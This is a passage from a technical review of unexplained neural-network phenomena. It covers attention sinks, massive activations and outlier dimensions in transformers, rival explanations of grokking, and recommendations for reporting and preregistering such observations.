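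The objection therefore corrects the NYU account more than it overturns it. Mao and colleagues' test compares whole vectors with thousands of entries, but the spike may depend on only one or a few hidden units. SiLU can leave those units almost unchanged while blocking most of the others. The new account explains why the squaring works in Qwen models too.

The claim that one coordinate controls the spike is less secure. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 for the first token in ten sentences and measured the share of attention this token received in the next layer. The share was normally 0.89. It fell to about 0.46 when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, and the massive activations disappeared. But it stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, which is roughly the value for ordinary tokens. Either the rest of the first token's vector can trigger the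 spike without coordinate 894, or the sink in that layer does not depend on the spike.

The fall from 0.89 to 0.46 suggests that spikes contribute to sinks in a standard model. It may understate their contribution, because the first token attends only to itself and the next few tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence with perfectly even attention, the first token would still receive an average of 0.29.

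In May 2026, Shi and colleagues published another account, which traces the origin to a single layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In that layer, the first token's vector is concentrated on coordinates that RMSNorm multiplies by large learned scales, so normalisation makes it much larger than other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Mao and colleagues measured their trigger after these scales had been applied, so a large scale may partly explain why the trigger coordinate stands out.

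Shi and colleagues also reject the usual explanation of sinks, attributing them to the first token's nearly constant vector rather than to softmax. Both probably play a part. The retraining experiments show that sinks disappear when attention weights no longer have to sum to one, so softmax creates the need for a sink, which a standard model makes using the constant vector.

All three accounts agree that the weights of an early feed-forward block create the spike by strongly amplifying something in the first token's normalised vector, and that the residual stream then preserves it. But they describe finished models and do not explain why training arrives at such weights, as Mao and colleagues say explicitly. When the NYU researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers, or with more attention, the largest activations still reached 688 and 637, but they built up over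 several layers instead of appearing in one. Models without the amplifier therefore still produce spikes, though smaller ones, and the amplifier is evidently an efficient way to make them.

### Gated attention

If heads use a sink to switch themselves off, a model with a built-in way to switch heads off should not need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens.

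| Model | Attention to first token | Largest activation (layer average) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Same gate, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |
| Same values for every token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The third and fourth models are controls, and they show that a gate removes much less of the sink if it can't close or can't respond to the current token. The last row was early evidence that the spikes and the sink can occur separately, because the spikes had nearly gone while the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention. The NYU researchers confirmed the main result in their own 7-billion-parameter model, where a gate computed from the current token cut the sink ratio from 46 to 4.5 per cent and a fixed gate left it at 42 per cent.

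Gating also improved the models. It lowered perplexity more than adding experts did, even though the extra experts added twice as many parameters as the gates, and it increased running time by less than 2 per cent. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the model with gates scored 58.8 on a test of long texts, compared with 31.7 for the model without them. Before the extension, at 32,000 tokens, the two models scored almost the same.

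A gate also adds a non-linearity between two matrices that otherwise act as one, so the improvement in perplexity doesn't establish that sinks had been making the ungated models worse. Qiu and colleagues got about two thirds of that improvement by normalising each head's output instead, which adds a non-linearity but no gate.

Whether a model needs its sinks also depends on whether it has been trained to work without them. Shi and colleagues removed the sink completely by masking the first token's whole input to attention in the layers after the spike. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five sets of questions then fell from 64.4 to 37.9. When they fine-tuned the model with the mask in place, it scored 62.2.

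### Outlier-safe pretraining

Gates deal with sinks and massive activations. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) targeted outlier dimensions by removing every part of the training recipe that treats coordinates differently. They replaced Adam with Muon, which has no preferred axes because rotating a matrix's gradient rotates Muon's step in the same way. They also used RMSNorm with a single scale, as Elhage and colleagues had, and added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread large values over many coordinates.

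Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, while that of standard models can exceed 1,800. After compression to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam, and training took only 2 per cent longer. This is the best evidence that the suspicion about Adam holds at a realistic training length. But Park and colleagues changed three things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed. Elhage and colleagues had already found that one of them, the single scale, has no effect on its own. A very large feature could also have survived in a direction that isn't aligned with any one coordinate, though that would hardly matter for compression.

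*TWEO* adds a term to the loss that penalises extreme activations. This reduced their magnitude from over 10,000 to under 20 without any change to the architecture. The penalty is a practical remedy, but its success doesn't identify the cause, because a penalty can suppress extreme activations whatever produces them.

Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, examined an earlier method for removing outliers that clips softmax so that attention weights can reach exactly zero. Models trained with it did worse at full precision when they were adapted to new tasks or given texts of a different length from those in training.

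New architectures can also bring the problem back. Attention residuals let a layer use attention to combine the outputs of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that converting Qwen3-0.6B to this design left its perplexity at 10.6 but raised its kurtosis to 93, and 8-bit compression then raised perplexity to 36.6.

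## Testing explanations against each other: grokking

To choose between several explanations that fit the same regularity, a researcher needs a case in which they predict different results, not more examples of the regularity. Grokking suits such tests because it appears in networks small enough to train hundreds of times.

### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on half of the table and reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose above guessing for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become near-perfect.

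The delay is beyond doubt, but how sudden the climb in test accuracy looks depends partly on the plot. A logarithmic axis gives the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps the same width as the stretch from 10 to 100, so a climb that looks abrupt there could take up most of a linear plot.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks were trained on 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations of five objects, removing another 1 per cent of the table lengthened the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore multiply that time by between five and eight. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training entries and never generalised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

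### Reverse-engineering modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network that has grokked gets its answers. Their task, addition modulo 113, has since become the standard case. They trained a one-layer transformer, with strong weight decay, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its test accuracy did not jump until around epoch 10,000.

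The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a 113-hour clock, and adds them by adding angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps.

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward blocks multiply these waves and combine the products, using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
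3. The last matrices give each possible answer c a score, called a logit, proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the right answer.

Wrapping around needs no extra step. With k = 1, the numbers 100 and 50 correspond to 100/113 and 50/113 of a turn. Together they make one full turn and 37/113 of another, which ends at the position of 37, the correct answer.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves easily separates it from the correct answer. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

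Nanda and colleagues found these waves using Fourier analysis, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies stood out in the embeddings, and later layers used five of them. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

They then used ablation to check that the network depends on the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the waves (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the output of the hidden units, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

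In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. A successful replacement shows that the researchers have correctly described what a component computes, whereas deleting the component shows only that the network needs it.

Networks trained from four more seeds learned the same algorithm, each using three or four frequencies, which differed from seed to seed. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post on this work, Nanda wrote that its main impact was to prove that such reverse-engineering is possible, and that people often overrate it.

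### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while visible performance jumps. They computed the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the logits, and the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and measuring the loss on the training data.

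For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the waves. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was starting to rely on the waves even for sums it had already memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank and the test loss fell, both sharply. The mechanism that generalises had therefore been growing for thousands of epochs, and test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been outweighing it.

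To compute these measures, a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network will use. One variant avoids this by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, but it still assumes that the network will use waves. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not predict when the jump will come.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights to be independent of the input, the network still placed the numbers on circles but combined them using a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

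The Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can perform. The Pizza gives a less certain answer when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. The Pizza's logits therefore contain an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

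The logits of the network with fixed attention depended on a − b in this way. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula explained 75 per cent, even though this network does not use the Clock. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have seemed a decent fit.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different attention strengths. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Among one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy, only 34 per cent had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock's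 trigonometry in every network that generalised with weight decay, but they had not weakened the attention. So an explanation of grokking should not depend on the details of the Clock.

### Four explanations of the delay

Even a complete account of the final algorithm does not explain why the network learns it so late, or why it replaces a solution that already fits every training example. All four main explanations use the fact that the training loss is still above zero when training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, so training can lower it further by making the network's predictions more confident.

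*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes two circuits (internal mechanisms) in the same network, one that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the circuit that gets large logits from small weights. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights with a total squared size of 100 to reach a given confidence, and the generalising circuit needs 50. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn, but can later reduce the penalty by relying on the generalising circuit. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with each extra training example, while the generalising circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which both circuits need the same total squared weight to reach a given confidence.

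The second explanation is that large initial weights cause grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted training and test loss against the weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, in *Omnigrok*. The training loss is L-shaped, staying low once the weights are large enough, while the test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data quickly, but it generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights into that range.

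*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the network's internal features. The network starts in the lazy regime, where these features hardly change from their initial state and it behaves like a linear model that uses them as fixed inputs. It can fit the training data this way but generalises badly if the features do not suit the task. Later it enters the rich regime and learns better features. Kumar and colleagues add that grokking requires a dataset large enough to make generalising possible but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

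The fourth explanation concerns numerical precision. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) observed that after the network has memorised its data, the gradient mostly points towards scaling up the existing weights. This enlarges all the logits and lowers the loss without changing any answers. Eventually the differences between logits become too large for the computer's precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16, their exponentials are too small to affect the softmax sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer disappears, and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

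| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Reducing the data below a critical size should reverse grokking |
| Large initial weights | Generalisation should wait until the weights have shrunk |
| Lazy to rich | Any change that makes the network learn features from the start should remove the delay |
| Softmax collapse | Better arithmetic should allow grokking without weight decay |

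### Observations that separate them

Varma and colleagues tested their prediction by training a network on all the sums until its accuracy was perfect, then continuing on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from very high to almost zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for a range of weight-decay strengths, as they had predicted. The other three explanations give no reason to expect ungrokking, since a network that already has good features and a suitable weight norm should not go back to memorising.

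Varma and colleagues also measured efficiency directly. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that had generalised did not. The theory gets weaker support from a further prediction, that some runs near the critical dataset size would settle at middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs did so, but the theory would also have allowed none, and the researchers suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

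The main evidence against the efficiency account comes from training without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Small networks trained on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 113, which had been stuck at chance, then grokked without weight decay. Their weights grew substantially as they grokked, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their explanation is incomplete for such cases, and suggested that gradient descent has a similar bias towards efficient solutions. This is possible even when the weights grow, because efficiency is the ratio of logit size to weight size, and the logits can grow faster.

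The result is more damaging to the idea that grokking is delayed because the weights take time to shrink, which also has trouble explaining the standard case. The learning rate and weight decay used by Nanda and colleagues cut every weight by 0.1 per cent per step, and each epoch was one step. If nothing had opposed this decay, the weights would have halved about every 700 epochs, but the delay lasted about 8,000. The gradient of the loss must have been opposing the decay.

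Starting with smaller weights removes the delay, but both the weight-norm account and the lazy-to-rich account predict this, so it does not distinguish them. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple linear models of training, lists other interventions that Kumar and colleagues tested, including scaling up the target values and scaling down the network's output. These also remove the delay but leave the initial weights unchanged, so they do distinguish the two accounts. The size of the weights therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects how lazily the network starts.

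In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues deleted the part of each gradient that only scales the weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay or first overfitting. This is strong evidence that scaling causes the delay in these networks. The result is compatible with the lazy-to-rich account, which Prieto and colleagues accept as an important part of the explanation. They add a reason why the network can get stuck during the transition from lazy to rich learning.

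None of these accounts covers every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for prediction. Linear regression has no internal features to learn and no softmax to collapse. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking can occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search.

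They could also produce grokking by adding irrelevant dimensions to the input. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay in modular addition by representing each number with 14 random binary digits instead of 113 separate symbols, so the task produces grokking only under some encodings. Both changes to the input probably work by altering how easy the data are to memorise.

The four explanations mostly answer different questions. The lazy regime explains why the network memorises first, efficiency explains why it later prefers the general rule, and scaling explains why the change takes so long or never happens. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the first two. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights among solutions that fit the data equally well. Weight decay can start or speed up the move to the rich regime.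 Varma and colleagues say an important question remains open: why the generalising circuit develops more slowly.

### Spikes in training

Without weight decay, the last layer's weights sometimes grow quickly until the training loss spikes, and then the cycle repeats. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and Zhai, 2022) found that unregularised networks grokked almost exclusively at the onset of these cycles. Many of the one-layer networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without any spikes, so spikes are not necessary for grokking when there is weight decay.

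Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the spikes to the rounding error behind softmax collapse. The spikes vanish with 64-bit numbers, even if only the loss is calculated that way. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the answers add up to zero. Rounding makes the gradient for the correct answer zero but leaves the others tiny and nonzero, so they no longer cancel and keep pushing the average weight vector of the last layer in one direction. This drift and the average activation reinforce each other and grow exponentially, until the correct-answer gradient reappears for some examples. By then Adam has adapted to near-zero gradients, so its update is about 50 times larger than in the previous epoch.

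The spikes are therefore artefacts of the arithmetic, but they still affect what the network learns. In modular division, each spike brought a step up in test accuracy. Power and colleagues' famous run was also modular division, with Adam and no weight decay, so rounding errors may well have helped it to generalise. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that plain gradient descent would need around 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with the usual loss and no weight decay. If the original setup still grokked in 64-bit arithmetic, that would be evidence against rounding errors having helped.

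### Signs in advance

To test whether a quantity can forecast grokking, researchers have to predict during each run, before they know whether the network will grok at all, and count false alarms. It isn't enough that the quantity changed before every jump in a set of finished runs.

The weight norm is not a general sign of grokking, because it falls during grokking when weight decay is used and can rise when it is not. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Notsawo and colleagues used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict whether a network would grok, but not when.

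*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tries to predict how long remains before a network groks from its spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a spectrum is spread over its values. The entropy falls before test accuracy rises, and its distance from a threshold explains about 54 per cent of the variance in the remaining time. The paper reports an average warning of 12,000 steps, about half the training run. But it counts the warning from the first step at which the prediction is within 20 per cent of the truth, which nobody can identify until the network has grokked. The fit uses 1,428 data points from only ten seeds, and it includes only runs that grokked, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

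A similar problem affects *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), which tracks how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. On SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and in 11 of these the measure spiked beforehand. The paper fits the length of the warning to the time of grokking as 0.149 × t^1.18, with an R² of 0.99. This fit is less impressive than it looks because the warning is the time of grokking minus the time of the spike, so if the spike comes early, the two quantities are almost the same. For the slowest runs, which grokked after about 115,000 steps, the formula gives a warning of about 140,000 steps, longer than those runs took to grok. The early spikes are still interesting, but only one run failed to grok, which is too few to tell how often a spike would occur without grokking.

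*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* sets a higher standard by aiming to forecast the timing of grokking for individual seeds, with error ranges, a controlled rate of false alarms and a test registered in advance. Its forecaster uses the weight norm and the timing of changes in the network's internal representations. A spectral indicator that needs no labels failed when checked on further runs, so indicators that have not gone through such a check deserve caution.

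### Anti-grokking

Most experiments stop soon after test accuracy rises. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin trained for much longer without weight decay and found that test accuracy can fall again while training accuracy stays perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happens without any change to the training data.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) gives a fuller account of two cases, a transformer doing modular addition and a small network trained on some of the MNIST handwritten digits. The digit network performed best after about a million steps and had collapsed by ten million. According to the abstract, accuracy returned to chance, but the digit network's accuracy fell only to about 50 per cent, above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

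Their main signal is the number of eigenvalues far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur limit in the shuffled weight matrices. Such eigenvalues suggest that a matrix has a few extremely large entries or a non-zero average. One was present just before accuracy collapsed, and they became numerous during the collapse. Other proposed measures, such as the weight norm and the sparsity of activations, tracked the original grokking but did not identify the collapse.

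The second signal, the power-law exponent alpha, is harder to use as a warning because someone who did not know the outcome could not have told whether to watch for a rise or a fall. In the digit network, its average fell from 2.9 at the peak to 1.1 after the collapse, but in modular addition alpha rose with the collapse.

Weight decay reduced both the extreme eigenvalues and the loss of accuracy in the digit network. This fits the view that weight decay preserves the general solution, but Varma and colleagues' theory assumes weight decay throughout, so it does not predict the collapse. The collapse occurs during long training without weight decay, conditions in which rounding errors can also inflate the weights. For networks trained with softmax, repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic would show whether anti-grokking is partly a numerical effect too.

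### Grokking in realistic training

The delay in grokking also appears in the test loss, which is continuous, so grokking, unlike many reported emergent abilities, is not mainly a product of all-or-nothing scoring. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. But a network can show the delay on one metric and not on another. Prieto and colleagues cite Humayun and colleagues' finding that, in many settings, a network's resistance to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool it) goes through grokking-like transitions.

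Attempts to produce grokking fail easily, even on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay in generalisation for addition modulo 113 when they trained on 60 per cent or more of the sums. With addition modulo 401, networks generalised immediately when trained on 20 or 30 per cent of the sums and never when trained on 5 or 10 per cent, so none of the fractions they tried produced a delay.

More importantly for language models, grokking did not appear when the data never repeated. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers to add five-digit numbers, continue repeated sequences, and pick out a particular kind of token. With new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, sometimes in sudden drops. With only 700 or 512 fixed examples, the same tasks produced grokking. Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have little chance to memorise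 it long before they generalise.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking with images, language and molecules by starting from unusually large weights, although the published version of *Omnigrok* describes the signals as "sometimes less dramatic". Grokking is therefore not limited to arithmetic, but these experiments do not show that ordinary training produces it. Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother curves in realistic tasks. Sharp grokking needs a memorising solution that is learned quickly, a general one that is learned slowly, and nothing in between, whereas a language model learns many circuits at different speeds.

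Some components of language models form before the abilities they support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which attention patterns that follow grammar emerged before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, by Zucchet and colleagues, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in performance. Both results resemble the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues measured, but neither shows a model generalising long after it has memorised. The survey concludes that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

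Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt to look for grokking itself in pretraining, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Pretraining has no fixed division into training and test examples, so they made one using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and its relevant context. They counted the pair as a training example if that phrase occurred in the training text, and as a test example if it did not. For all five grammatical phenomena they studied, the model improved later on the test pairs than on the training pairs.

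This is delayed generalisation, but it may not have the same cause as grokking. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which a model learns earlier anyway. The delay would be better evidence of grokking if it remained when both groups of phrases used equally common words, and if the model had clearly memorised the phrases in the training text before it improved on the others.

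## Reporting a pattern that has no explanation yet

Power and colleagues reported grokking before anyone could explain it, and Conjecture did the same with GPT-2's outliers. Other researchers could then reproduce both patterns and look for causes. Many observations can't be followed up this way because the only record is a plot of one model, without the settings or code used to produce it. Jeffares and van der Schaar complain that researchers often have to rediscover or reimplement a phenomenon, each in a slightly different setting, before they can study it.

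### What to include

To let readers reproduce the plot, a report should give the model's name and size, the checkpoint if there are several, the input text, the number format, the software version and its loading options, and preferably the code.

The report should also list every case the researcher examined. If a pattern appears in seven of twelve models, the five without it are some of the best evidence about its cause. Petrov and colleagues, for example, suspected that pooling caused weight banding because AlexNet had no banding. The report should also include a paragraph on explanations that failed. Elhage and colleagues reported that neither LayerNorm nor rounding put the outliers on the coordinate axes, which left later researchers with fewer possible causes to test.

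Jeffares and van der Schaar offer a checklist, much of which applies to patterns that nobody can explain. They ask for the simplest and the most complex settings in which the phenomenon appears. They also ask whether the researchers have controlled for the choice of metric and the scale of the initial weights, whether they recorded ambiguous results, and whether readers can tell which claims are speculative.

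Even when a pattern has no explanation, the description of it can be wrong, as it was when Conjecture called GPT-2's weights nearly Gaussian. The note was still a good example of how to publish guesses, because Conjecture labelled its explanations as hypotheses and suggested ways to check them. These included measuring how far the weights move in a model whose initial state is known, and starting training from non-Gaussian weights to see whether they end up Gaussian anyway.

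### From a loose claim to a checkable one

In the small and medium GPT-2 models, the matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the stream itself grows exponentially with depth, but those matrices grow much less. After a first look, people might summarize both observations as "weights grow exponentially with depth", but that claim is doubtful for XL.

The researcher first has to say which weights the pattern covers. Each GPT-2 block has six main matrices (query, key, value, attention output, and the two feed-forward matrices), and the model comes in four sizes, so there are 24 curves to plot. The growth that Conjecture saw is clear in only four of them, those for the attention output and second feed-forward matrices in the two smaller models. A reader who saw only those four would think the pattern was general.

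The choice of measure also matters, because a matrix's norm depends on how many entries it has. The second feed-forward matrix is 3,072 by 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 by 1,024 in GPT-2 medium, so its norm would be a third higher in the medium model even if the typical entries were equally large. The root mean square of the entries avoids this problem. A researcher could use it to properly check another of Conjecture's observations, that the small and medium models have substantially larger weights than Large and XL.

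Claiming that a quantity grows exponentially requires more evidence than claiming that it grows. If a quantity doubles between the first and last of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, then halfway through, an exponential curve is at 1.41 times the starting value and a straight line is at 1.5 times. Ordinary scatter between neighbouring blocks could easily hide that 6 per cent difference. If the quantity grows fivefold, the halfway values are 2.24 and 3, which should be easy to tell apart.

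A report that another group could check might then contain the following:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In GPT-2 small and medium, the matrices that write to the residual stream have larger entries in later blocks |
| Material | OpenAI's released weights for all four sizes, loaded without processing, and a freshly initialised copy of each |
| Measure | Root mean square of the entries, for all six matrices in every block |
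| Shape | The errors of a straight line and of an exponential, fitted to the same points |
| Exceptions | Much weaker growth in Large and XL; query, key and first feed-forward matrices that stay level or fall early and then level off |
| Guess | In Large and XL, LayerNorm's scales grow instead |
| Against the claim | No rise in the raw weights, or a rise that vanishes when one outlier coordinate is left out |
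| Against the guess | Scales in Large and XL that stay level with depth |

OpenAI released only one training run of each GPT-2 size, so nobody can say whether a second GPT-2 small would show the same pattern. The report should include this limitation and could add the same plots for the PolyPythias models, which have ten seeds per size.

### Guesses repeated as facts

Labelling a guess matters because readers often repeat it without the label. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt criticised papers that present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations using their statistics over a batch of training examples. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and wrote that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of activations during training. They never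 said how to measure that change, yet another paper that year already described the shift as a well-known reason that deep networks are hard to train. Later work suggested that Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation may be wrong.

Lipton and Steinhardt include their own work among the examples they criticize. Steinhardt had once written that high dimensionality gives an attacker more room to construct attacks, but he had run no experiment on the effect of dimensionality.

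The 2014 paper on dropout compares the method to sexual reproduction at some length, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation". A report on an unexplained pattern could likewise put guesses in their own section. People may still quote a guess as a result, but anyone who looks up the source will see that it was a guess.

A name can also imply an untested explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt object to technical terms whose everyday meaning suggests something that nobody has shown. "Attention sink" suggests a drain for surplus attention, which later turned out to be roughly right, and "curse of depth" suggests that depth causes the harm. It is better to name a new pattern after what was measured, as "massive activation" does.

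### Predictions registered in advance

Jeffares and van der Schaar also recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Researchers can't preregister a pattern they didn't expect, but after finding it they can register a prediction about models they have not yet examined, naming the models, the measure and the result that would count as failure. This is most useful where the analysis leaves many choices open. For instance, the power-law exponent alpha can change a lot with the cutoff, so registering the cutoff in advance removes the temptation to try several.

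Preregistration is weaker here than in medicine, where the patients' results don't exist yet when the prediction is registered. Anyone can download Pythia and plot its weights in a few minutes, so it is hard to verify that researchers registered a prediction before looking. Training models with new random seeds after registering the prediction solves this, but the compute required rises quickly with model size.

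Registering a prediction also doesn't rule out artefacts that repeat reliably. The probe that Méloux and colleagues trained on a random BERT did better than chance on new sentences, so it would have passed a registered replication. A prediction can also be too specific, for example if it includes the coordinate where a new run will have its outlier.

### Notes, papers and catalogues

The form of publication affects how soon other people hear of a pattern and how carefully anyone checks it first.

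| Form | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short research note | Can appear within days and leave the puzzle open | Usually no outside check before publication |
| Forum post | As quick, with public comments | Scrutiny depends on who happens to read it |
| Workshop paper | Some review, and an audience interested in such findings | Little space for controls |
| Full paper | Closer review and room for many cases | Takes months, and reviewers expect more than an observation |
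| Shared catalogue | Easy to find and extend | Depends on its maintainers |

Fast publication can work well when readers respond. Conjecture published its note quickly as an experiment, and commenters caught the mistake about Gaussian weights. But most notes don't get that attention, and a reader cannot tell whether a note with no corrections is correct or was never checked.

Full papers get more scrutiny, but reviewers' tastes can distort them. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, reviewers highly value technical novelty, which may push researchers towards needlessly complex models and mathematics. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations, and meant it as a sober comment on how reviewing works. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. Those standards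 put a plain observation with good controls at a disadvantage.

Workshops are a reasonable middle course, and several have focused on this kind of work. One at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019 asked specifically for "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets". A researcher can also publish the same work in more than one form, as Nanda did with an analysis of grokking that came out first as a blog post and later as a paper.

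Observations are also scattered, and catalogues address this by gathering them in one place. The Deep Learning Phenomena project collects documented phenomena with reproducible experiments. Contributors can submit a text file to add a phenomenon, or attach a related paper to an existing entry. The project is close to what Jeffares and van der Schaar ask for. They hope that shared, well-coded examples of phenomena could help this research as benchmark datasets helped research on new methods, and they want publication norms to reward such exploratory work.

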